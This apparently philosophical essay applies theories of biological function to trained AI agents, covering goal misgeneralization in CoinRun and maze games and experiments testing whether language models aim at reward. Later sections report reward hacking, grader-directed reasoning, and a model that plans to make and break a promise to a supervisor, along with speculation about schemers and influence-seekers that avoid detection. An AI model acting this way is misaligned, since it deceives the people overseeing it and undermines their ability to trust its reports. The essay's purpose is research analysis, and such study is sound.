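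The denial does point to a difference in *why* they take the key. The teacher takes it because it led to the door, and the student because the teacher took it. But if the door had been worthless, the teacher would have learned to take the coin, and the student would have copied that, so the door also helps explain the student's choice. Butlin acknowledges this, but holds that the door explains the student's choice only through the origin of the training data. But the door also explains a copied file's choice only through the origin of the file, so he needs a reason why goals survive the copying of weights but not the copying of outputs.

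One possible reason is that copying a file preserves the mechanism behind the choices, while a student may make the same choices by different means. A teacher that calculates several moves ahead might produce a student that only remembers the move for each position. The two would probably behave differently in positions outside the student's training. But this is a difference in their present mechanisms, and the type of training is only a rough guide to mechanism. A student might learn to look ahead because doing so helped it match the teacher, and a teacher trained by Q-learning doesn't look ahead at all.

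Butlin's distinction looks more useful when the imitation is imperfect. Suppose a student picks the teacher's move 99 per cent of the time, independently at each step, in a task of 100 moves. It will match the teacher throughout in only about 37 per cent of attempts. The teacher met the consequences of its own mistakes during training and could learn to recover from them. A student trained only on the teacher's successful games may never have seen such positions. So the lack of any effect of the student's outputs on its later inputs during training can help explain why it does badly after a mistake.

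However, developers can fix this weakness without rewarding the student. They let the student play and have the teacher supply the right move for each position it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The student can then learn to recover from its mistakes, although its feedback still concerns one move at a time. By Butlin's criterion it presumably still has no goal, even though it no longer has the weakness that seemed to come with lacking one.

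Butlin could answer that his account is about standards of success and isn't meant to predict behaviour. Suppose the teacher has a bad habit of wasting a move before opening the door, and the student fails to pick it up. The student has improved on the teacher in points but made an error by the standard of what its training rewarded. Butlin's view helps here because it explains why we shouldn't simply assume that the student is trying to score points.

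Even so, the student's habit of taking the key could have the *function* of earning points. It is a copy, in Millikan's sense, of the teacher's habit, and the developers may have chosen that teacher because it scored well. Someone who accepts this can agree with Butlin that the student and teacher learned differently, and still expect a student that closely matches its teacher to cause the same problems when deployed.

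## When a trained agent pursues the wrong goal

Someone who knows exactly what training rewarded can still be badly wrong about what the trained agent will do in a new environment. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Their only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, the agents played the game well.

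Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents mostly ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging monsters and jumping over obstacles. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. It happened even though the agents had been rewarded only for getting the coin.

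### How often the agent missed the coin

The failure is hard to measure because an agent that just runs to the right will hit many coins on the way. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent trained to get coins therefore did less than four percentage points better than a program that couldn't see them, and even this advantage may come from its skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

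Armstrong and colleagues scored their agent differently from Langosco and colleagues, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Langosco and colleagues worked out how many coins an agent would miss if it couldn't see them, and their agent missed somewhat fewer. Seeing the coin may therefore have slightly affected its moves.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and moving the coin in more levels helped further. In 1,000 training levels, 20 would have a moved coin. An agent that ignores coins but picks up 55 per cent of the moved ones by accident would miss 9, losing less than 1 per cent of the available reward. But it would do no better in the other 980 levels than an agent that looks for the coin, so even this small loss is enough for training to favour the agent that looks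 for it.

Reliance on location was harder to remove in another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a block of squares around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse still relied on location until the block was quite large.

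### Competence at the wrong task

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. Researchers then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe its own past rewards, and it received repeated penalties and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a breakdown rather than goal misgeneralization.

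Langosco and colleagues propose drawing this line by comparing two explanations of a path, one in which something was heading for a goal and one in which a simple device was reacting to whatever lay in front of it. They tried this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When the path led to the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more likely). When the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, so the goal explanation had a probability of about 7 per cent.

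Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour. A system has a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, even if it doesn't represent the goal or want anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system's behaviour in a new setting fits a task other than the intended one, though it could do the intended task there after a little tuning.

Butlin uses the word "goal" differently from Shah and colleagues. By his criterion, the CoinRun agent has a goal because its moves affected what it saw next and its training promoted reward over whole levels. That reward came only from coins, so an agent that runs past a coin may be succeeding at a goal in Shah and colleagues' sense while failing at one in Butlin's.

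### The agent has malfunctioned

If training selected for getting coins, an agent that leaves a coin behind has failed at its function. Sober's causal test gives this view some support. If the experimenters had removed the wall from a training level, the agent would still have earned its 10 points by reaching the coin. If they had removed the coin instead, the agent would have earned nothing by reaching the wall. Reaching the wall therefore accompanied success without causing it, just as a heart's thumping accompanies the pumping of blood.

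The test doesn't exclude *running right*, however, because the agent reached the coin by running right. This helped cause the reward, so training selected for it too, just as natural selection favoured every step between the antelope's altered haemoglobin and its survival.

Anyone who thinks a tool's function is whatever its designer intended will also say that the agent has failed. So will a follower of Millikan who thinks the training program had the function of producing an agent that gets the coin. The agent would then be like a chameleon that turns brown on a green leaf, badly made but still supposed to match. But nothing in the training went wrong. The program had to raise the reward on the levels it received, and it did. "Malfunction" seems the wrong word because the agent still reliably gets the coin when someone puts it back in its old levels, whereas a diseased heart can't pump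 even in a healthy body.

### The agent is outside its Normal conditions

On Millikan's theory, a thing can fail at its function without being defective. The agent's past successes determine its Normal conditions, and those successes all depended on a coin at the right-hand end. On this view, running right is for getting coins, but it can't do that in the new levels. Garson's theory supports the same conclusion if it is extended to machines, since running right won out over other behaviour by leading to coins.

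A moth at a lamp is in much the same position as such an agent. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects in three dimensions and found that they turn their backs to the light, so they fly at right angles to it instead of steering towards it. Under a natural night sky the brightest direction is usually up, so this reflex keeps an insect level. Near a lamp the reflex still works normally, but the brightest direction may not be up. Inferring from the moth's path that the reflex is for reaching lights would be a mistake, and so would assuming that an agent found at the right-hand wall was trying to reach the wall.

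On this reading, we can't excuse every failure by calling an unfamiliar setting abnormal, because an agent's Normal conditions depend on how it works. To explain how running right used to earn points, we have to mention where the coins were. Suppose a different agent had learned to spot the coin and steer towards it. The explanation of its successes would mention that the coin was visible, but not that it was on the right. A visible coin in the middle of the level would leave this agent within its Normal conditions, so if it ran past, we couldn't blame abnormal conditions. We therefore need to know something about an agent's mechanism, as well as its training levels, to identify its Normal conditions.

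### Only the designers were disappointed

The agent may have performed its function correctly. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so no agent ever did better by heading for one instead of the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* holds that optimisation gives a clear sense of a goal, but here the optimisation fits two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

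Neander's reasoning about frogs implies that if the agent's moves depend on the layout of the level and hardly at all on the coin, its function is to respond to the layout. Papineau looks for the most immediate effect a part is supposed to have, which here might be moving the character to the right. By either standard, the agent succeeds when it reaches the wall. Cummins would reach a similar verdict without appealing to the agent's history, because the agent's parts now help it get the character to the right. Shea's account is less decisive, because in training the agent robustly produced both outcomes, getting the coin and reaching the end, and both led to or came with reward. Someone who accepts indeterminacy, as Bergman does, can say that there is no fact about whether the agent has failed.

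*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result about such cases. The result applies when the same behaviour is best for two goals in every training situation, but in some new situation whatever is best for the second goal is very bad for the first.

1. Take an agent that pursues the second goal well everywhere.
2. In every training situation, what it does is the best behaviour for the second goal, and therefore also for the first.
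3. So if training may produce any capable agent that does best by the first goal in those situations, it may produce this one.
4. In the new situation, this agent does very badly by the first goal.

The result shows that such an agent is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training doesn't pick at random from all the agents that would do well.

### Evidence that could favour one reading

Returning the agent to its old levels can test for a malfunction, and examining its internals can help decide between the other two readings. The training method, PPO, trains an "actor" that chooses the moves and a connected "critic" that estimates future reward. The training program uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and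 the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before it. So the actor's proxy was moving right and the critic's was being at the wall, even though the same rewards had shaped both. A follower of Neander could conclude that neither part has the function of responding to coins. A follower of Millikan could accept all these findings and still say that the running is *for* coins. Experiments on the finished agent can show what it responds to, but not which theory of function is correct.

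The training history is more helpful when it includes cases that separate the candidates. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, worth 1 point each, while monsters chased it and took a point whenever they caught it. The agent could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes, which lasted 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than it could have.

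This agent's history seems to have distinguished apples from shields, since only apples earned points. But it hardly distinguished "always prefer shields" from "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the environment both with and without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

The mouse in the maze is a clearer case of failure. Once the cheese was sometimes placed away from the corner during training, the mouse lost reward by going to the corner. If it still went there, it was failing by a standard in its own history, regardless of what its designers wanted. The original CoinRun agent never lost reward in this way during training. Depending on which theory of function one accepts, one can say that it was outside its Normal conditions or that getting coins was never its function.

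### The same rewards can produce different agents

All three readings explain the failure afterward, but none would have let anyone predict before the test which way the agent would run. A selected function specifies what counts as success, and many mechanisms could have succeeded in the training levels. Predicting the agent's behavior requires knowing which of these mechanisms it acquired.

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal because they involve simpler features or occur more often. In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent mainly had to find keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it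 needed only half of them.

But a learner may not have the bias its behaviour suggests. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, suggesting that it favoured colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a network can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one.

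Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the mazes. They then had each agent choose between a red line and a green one. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green grid of its input image can't detect a red line on black, so it goes to a yellow gem instead and appears to be choosing by colour. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of these strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

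The designers wanted the same thing from all these agents and rewarded the same outcome. If that determines their function, agents with the same function can behave in opposite ways. Someone who follows Neander could say that the agents have different functions, because training reinforced the red grid in some and the green grid in others. But then we have to test or inspect an agent to find out its function, because knowing what training rewarded isn't enough.

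### How far a training history predicts behaviour

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what agents would do in new settings from the tasks they had trained on. The agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 such objects, then trained copies of every agent further on each of 8 red or black objects. This produced 108 agents with different training histories. They trained others with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never encountered, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 mazes per pair.

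Each agent's choices were largely consistent. Giving each object a single score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicts which object the agent will choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The training didn't require this consistency, since the reward depended only on reaching the one object that was the goal at that stage.

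Brown and Young found three patterns in the choices:

- Some features stood out more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.
- Early training left traces. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue things and diamonds.
- A familiar feature could block a new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses cared much less about crosses than one trained only on red crosses. Psychologists have found similar blocking in animals that learn to associate a signal with food.

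Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target. For example, suppose all values start at 0, the target is 1, and an object's colour and shape share any shortfall equally. Training on red crosses then raises red and cross to 0.5 each. If the agent has already trained on red diamonds, red is worth 0.5 before training on red crosses begins, so the shortfall is only 0.5 and each feature gains 0.25.

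| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first three agents all value a red cross at 1, so testing them on red crosses wouldn't tell them apart. But given a choice between a blue diamond and a green cross, the first agent will prefer the cross and the other two the diamond. The last two rows differ only in the order of training, and crosses end up worth twice as much when they come first in training.

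In the full model, features can also differ in how much of the shortfall they take up. The fitted strengths were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Training on a red cross therefore gives about two thirds of the value to the shape, while training on a red diamond gives slightly more than half to the colour. Consistent with this, the real agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, and the one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things.

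With one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear match-ups. On a version of the measure that ignores runs in which the agent reached neither object, it was right 79.0 per cent of the time. These figures are for the same agents Brown and Young used to fit the model, but its predictions were hardly worse for agents they left out. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of those with two stages much better than chance.

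A model that used only the last stage of training identified the preferred object in 77.3 per cent of clear match-ups. Even if theories that count only recent selection are right about an agent's function, a forecaster who ignored earlier training would make worse predictions. A model that treated both stages as simultaneous still got 87.1 per cent, so the order of the stages mattered much less overall. Order had a strong effect only when the two objects shared a feature.

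These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each history, and the agents trained by Ramanauskas and Şimşek show how much a seed can matter. The finding that shape counts for more than colour may also reflect this type of image network. Langosco's agent, by contrast, preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The predictions also relied on observations of trained agents, not only on a record of what training had rewarded. The model's 57 numbers include measures of how strongly the network responds to crosses, red and the other features. Brown and Young obtained the numbers by watching hundreds of similar agents make choices in unfamiliar mazes. Developers of a large language model could list the stages of its training, but they can't train hundreds of versions of it to find out which features it responds to most strongly.

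## Testing whether a language model aims at reward

The CoinRun agent's only input was the pixels of its game, which didn't show that a training program was giving it points. A large language model is pre-trained on text about reinforcement learning, exam marking and software tests, and it could use this information to infer what its own training program probably rewards.

Training can therefore make a behaviour more common because it earned reward, even if the model doesn't now behave that way *in order to* earn reward. The history of a behaviour doesn't settle the model's present aims. Natural selection shaped rabbits to leave descendants, but a rabbit presumably has no idea what a descendant is. It runs from foxes and mates when it can, and has descendants as a result. People do understand reproduction, yet many use contraception. An aim can coincide with what selection favoured, as when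 a king tries to produce an heir, but we can't assume that it does.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people often confuse these claims. The training program uses reward to change the weights. Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it acts, its network processes information about rubbish and bins, and the reward strengthens whatever processing led to the action. The robot may learn to seek out rubbish without representing reward internally. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from early 2026, considers an extreme case in which a model scores well with no concept of reward because it has memorised a good action for every training situation.

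Turner's argument shows that we can't infer a model's aim from its training signal, but a model could still come to aim at reward, even through the mechanism he describes. Suppose a coding model reasons that the hidden tests will probably include an empty list, handles that case, and earns a reward. The reward then strengthens the reasoning about tests along with everything else that led to the answer. The robot can't learn this way if it has no concept of a test, but a language model has that concept before reinforcement learning begins.

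*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several signs that models reason about their graders, the automated processes that score their outputs. In one test, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model gave an even number. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of a grader, the model earned less reward on training tasks.

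The Fable result suggests that a state representing the grader helped produce rewarded behaviour, which is part of what Dretske's idea of recruitment requires. But a model could represent a grader without aiming at its approval, just as a student may know that her essay will get a mark and still care mainly about the subject.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model will behave the same way as one that aims to do what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

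Højmark and colleagues taught the beliefs through further training rather than stating them in the prompt, because capable models often suspect a test when the prompt states them. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a trap and chose the style that users supposedly preferred.

1. They described two imaginary worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python), while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
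2. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, training manuals and transcripts of meetings. These described what the party wanted but not how AI models responded, so that a model couldn't simply imitate the behaviour it read about.
3. They trained one copy of the model on the documents from each world, using ordinary next-token prediction on about 20 million tokens.
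4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and leadership wants loops − rate when leadership wants comprehensions and the grader wants loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds instead of the raw rate, because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent is only four points, but it raises the odds from 19 to 99.

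They included an opposing party because their first experiments taught only one party's preference at a time, which caused a problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law required comprehensions. It reasoned that leadership must endorse the law and started using comprehensions. In the same way, a model might follow a grader's preference because it takes that preference as a clue to what users want. This explanation fails if the model has also learned that users want the opposite.

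The full experiment had four parties: the grader, the leadership, the users of language models, and a fictional EU regulation that served as a control. It also covered two more neutral choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. With six pairs of parties, three choices and two directions, the experiment required training 36 copies of each version of o3. The four versions all came from a single capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

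### What changed during o3's training

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a broken promise. It was smaller on a set of real-world programming exercises and on coding tasks combined with moral dilemmas, and some pairs of parties showed no clear growth on those tasks.

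A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also taught the model about conflicts between honesty and finishing a task. They then tested it in a setting where it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points |
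|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded completion. But once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise far less often, keeping it in 91 per cent of runs even though leadership supposedly wanted the task done. So its honesty in those runs isn't good evidence that it cared about honesty or about its developers' wishes. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

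In one run, the model wrote out reasoning that fits this explanation. It recalled that leadership regarded breaking a commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that an honest admission of failure wouldn't pass them. It decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

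### Checking the measure

To check that the method did not always find a preference for the grader, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the favoured party in all three. In the model trained to please the grader, for instance, the gap between grader and users was 81 points on comprehensions.

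The method did less well on the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader, and to the training to please users, which had worked least well. This explanation is plausible, and the training did move the model towards users. But the result means the method measures changes more reliably than it identifies which party a model favours overall.

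Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which means using tricks to get a high score. A model might learn to skip difficult tests without ever thinking about reward, but one would expect a model that cheats in many different ways to be more focused on its grader. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In its version of Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, up from 2. Redwood had independently judged that the training affected Kimi less.

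One possible explanation for the o3 results is that later versions had simply learned the documents better. The steady gaps between the other parties don't rule this out. A model with no preference between pleasing users and following EU law will show no gap between them however well it has learned the documents, but better learning could magnify a slight preference for the grader that was there from the start. Højmark and colleagues checked this explanation, and also whether longer reasoning gave later versions more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that neither accounts for the change. They can't exclude an unnoticed difference between the documents about the grader and those about the other parties. On some tasks, the models also rarely recalled the documents' contents.

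The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

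### Whether a taught belief reveals a standing aim

The early and late versions of o3 received the same documents, but the late version responded to them much more. Something about the late version must have made it more responsive before it received them. This counts against a possible objection, that the documents created the preference they were supposed to reveal, although a model that has just received thousands of pages about graders will probably reason about graders more than it otherwise would.

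That may have been a readiness to follow a grader when the subject comes up, which is weaker than a standing aim that leads a model to look for graders. Højmark and colleagues also gave the early and late versions tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. Although the two versions responded very differently to taught beliefs, they hardly differed on these tasks. They wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions directed at a grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So it isn't clear that the late version thought about graders more often than the early one when neither had been taught anything new about them.

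The preference for comprehensions also has a more innocent explanation. In one of the documents, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python. A model that aimed to write good code might follow the grader's preferences because it took the grader to be the best judge of quality. This explanation fits the broken promises less well, because the model described its plan as deception in its reasoning.

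Psychologists test whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of food by changing how much it wants the food. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model expected the grader to reward, but not how much it valued reward, and it's hard to see how anyone could change that without changing much else. Their definition also deliberately covers both models that want approval for its own sake and those that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to their weights.

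### Why an aim at reward might spread

*Physics of RL* uses a simple model to ask when training should favour reasoning about reward over getting better at each task directly. Suppose a model reasons about reward in a proportion *p* of its attempts. These attempts earn *r* on average and the others earn *l*, so

expected reward = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

The post gives each of these quantities an underlying score that training can raise or lower, and an S-shaped curve converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the push on a score is the slope of the expected reward with respect to that score. For example, suppose *p* = 0.01, *r* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.4.

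- The push towards reasoning about reward is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *l*) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002.
- The push towards greater skill at the task itself is (1 − *p*) × *l*(1 − *l*) = 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24.

The second push is 120 times as strong. If the model trains on only one kind of task, its direct skill will probably catch up before reasoning about reward becomes common, and that reasoning will then no longer have an advantage.

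Spreading the same amount of training over 120 unrelated kinds of task gives each direct skill only a 120th of the practice, because learning to sort lists doesn't help with booking flights. If reasoning about reward carries over fully from one kind of task to another, it benefits from all the practice, and the two pushes become equal. If the model had reasoned about reward in only one attempt in 1,000 at the start, the pushes would become equal at about 1,200 kinds of task. The post's own simulations follow a similar pattern, in which the rarer such reasoning is at first, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

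The post calls this a toy model with many unrealistic assumptions. For example, it treats reasoning about reward and direct skill as independent, but guessing what the hidden tests contain is little use to a language model that can't write code. Arithmetic also carries over between many kinds of task, so varied training should favour it for the same reason. The argument applies to general strategies, and reasoning about reward has to compete with all the others.

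In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The Price equation can record how far a trait has spread, while this framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that made it spread. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that researchers could use such measurements as a common way to test arguments about why traits spread, most of which are still qualitative. The o3 experiment compared earlier and later stages of one run, so it doesn't test the toy model's prediction about varied training. A direct test would train copies of one model for equally long, some on few kinds of task and others on many, and then compare their grader gaps.

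### Other things a model might aim at

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who thinks reward-seeking is plausible should also take some related aims seriously. In training, an action leads to a reward, the reward causes the training program to reinforce the action, and the reinforcement shapes the model that the company deploys. A model could aim at any stage of this process.

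- A *reward-seeker* wants a high score in the current episode.
- A *return-seeker* wants its current action to be followed by as much reward as possible. If an episode gives 2 points after the first action and 5 after the last, the total is 7, but the last action's return is only 5. Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode, and both aims then lead to the same behaviour.
- An *influence-seeker* wants to be the model that does the work after deployment, and will give up reward if that helps.

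Redwood Research's case for all three is that each is a single, simple goal that applies everywhere and earns high scores. A *schemer* seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal, so it needs extra reasoning to stop seeking reward once reward no longer helps. The model never uses that reasoning during training, so the reasoning may fade, leaving a model that seeks reward or influence for its own sake. This argument is speculative, and Redwood Research expects any real model to have a mixture of motives.

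The post describes a test that could separate some of these aims. Developers give the model full control over its training inside an isolated system, and truthfully tell it so. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will notice. An influence-seeker should leave the reward alone, because a model that misbehaves is less likely to be deployed. The test works only if the model believes what it is told, and a model that has learned to suspect tests may not believe it. The experiment with taught beliefs could also miss an influence-seeker, because it might side with leadership if it thought leadership decided which models to deploy.

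### When the aim matches the function

If reasoning about the grader helped o3 earn reward, then by Sober's causal standard training selected *for* that reasoning. Someone who accepts training as a form of selection can say that the reasoning's function is to earn reward. When the late version breaks a promise because it expects the grader to approve, its present aim matches that function. In the experiment the belief was false and no reward followed, so the attempt failed, much as a frog's does when it snaps at a pellet. In real training, the model's beliefs about its grader are often correct, and such attempts would then succeed.

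This differs from the case of the CoinRun agent, whose running was arguably for getting coins but no longer got them. A reward-seeking model may do exactly what its training selected for and still be dishonest, because its developers wanted honesty but rewarded something else. Developers therefore shouldn't be reassured if a model's aims match its function. On Millikan's theory, the model may also have a derived function of being honest, which would conflict with the function it got from training.

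The list of related aims raises the same problem as the frog. Training favoured actions that earned reward, and in doing so favoured actions that the program reinforced and that shaped the deployed model. One can describe the function at any of these levels, just as one can say that the frog's detector is for small dark things, flies or food. Unlike a frog, which can't distinguish flies from food and choose between them, a language model can represent reward and deployment separately and give up one for the other. A test that forces this choice could show which of them the model aims at, even if its training history doesn't determine a single function.

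Such an aim may be hard to train away. Engineers could add scans to the X-ray network's training data in which the marker didn't match the disease. But if developers add tasks where the reward doesn't match what they intended, a reward-seeker will do better on those tasks, just as a network that copies wrong labels gets a lower loss. If they improve the grader until it rewards only what they want, a reward-seeker and an honest model will behave alike in training and get the same reward, so training won't select one over the other. Developers could instead look for signs of reward-seeking and keep changing the training until the signs disappear. Redwood Research warns that this also selects among models, and that those left may include influence-seekers that have avoided notice.
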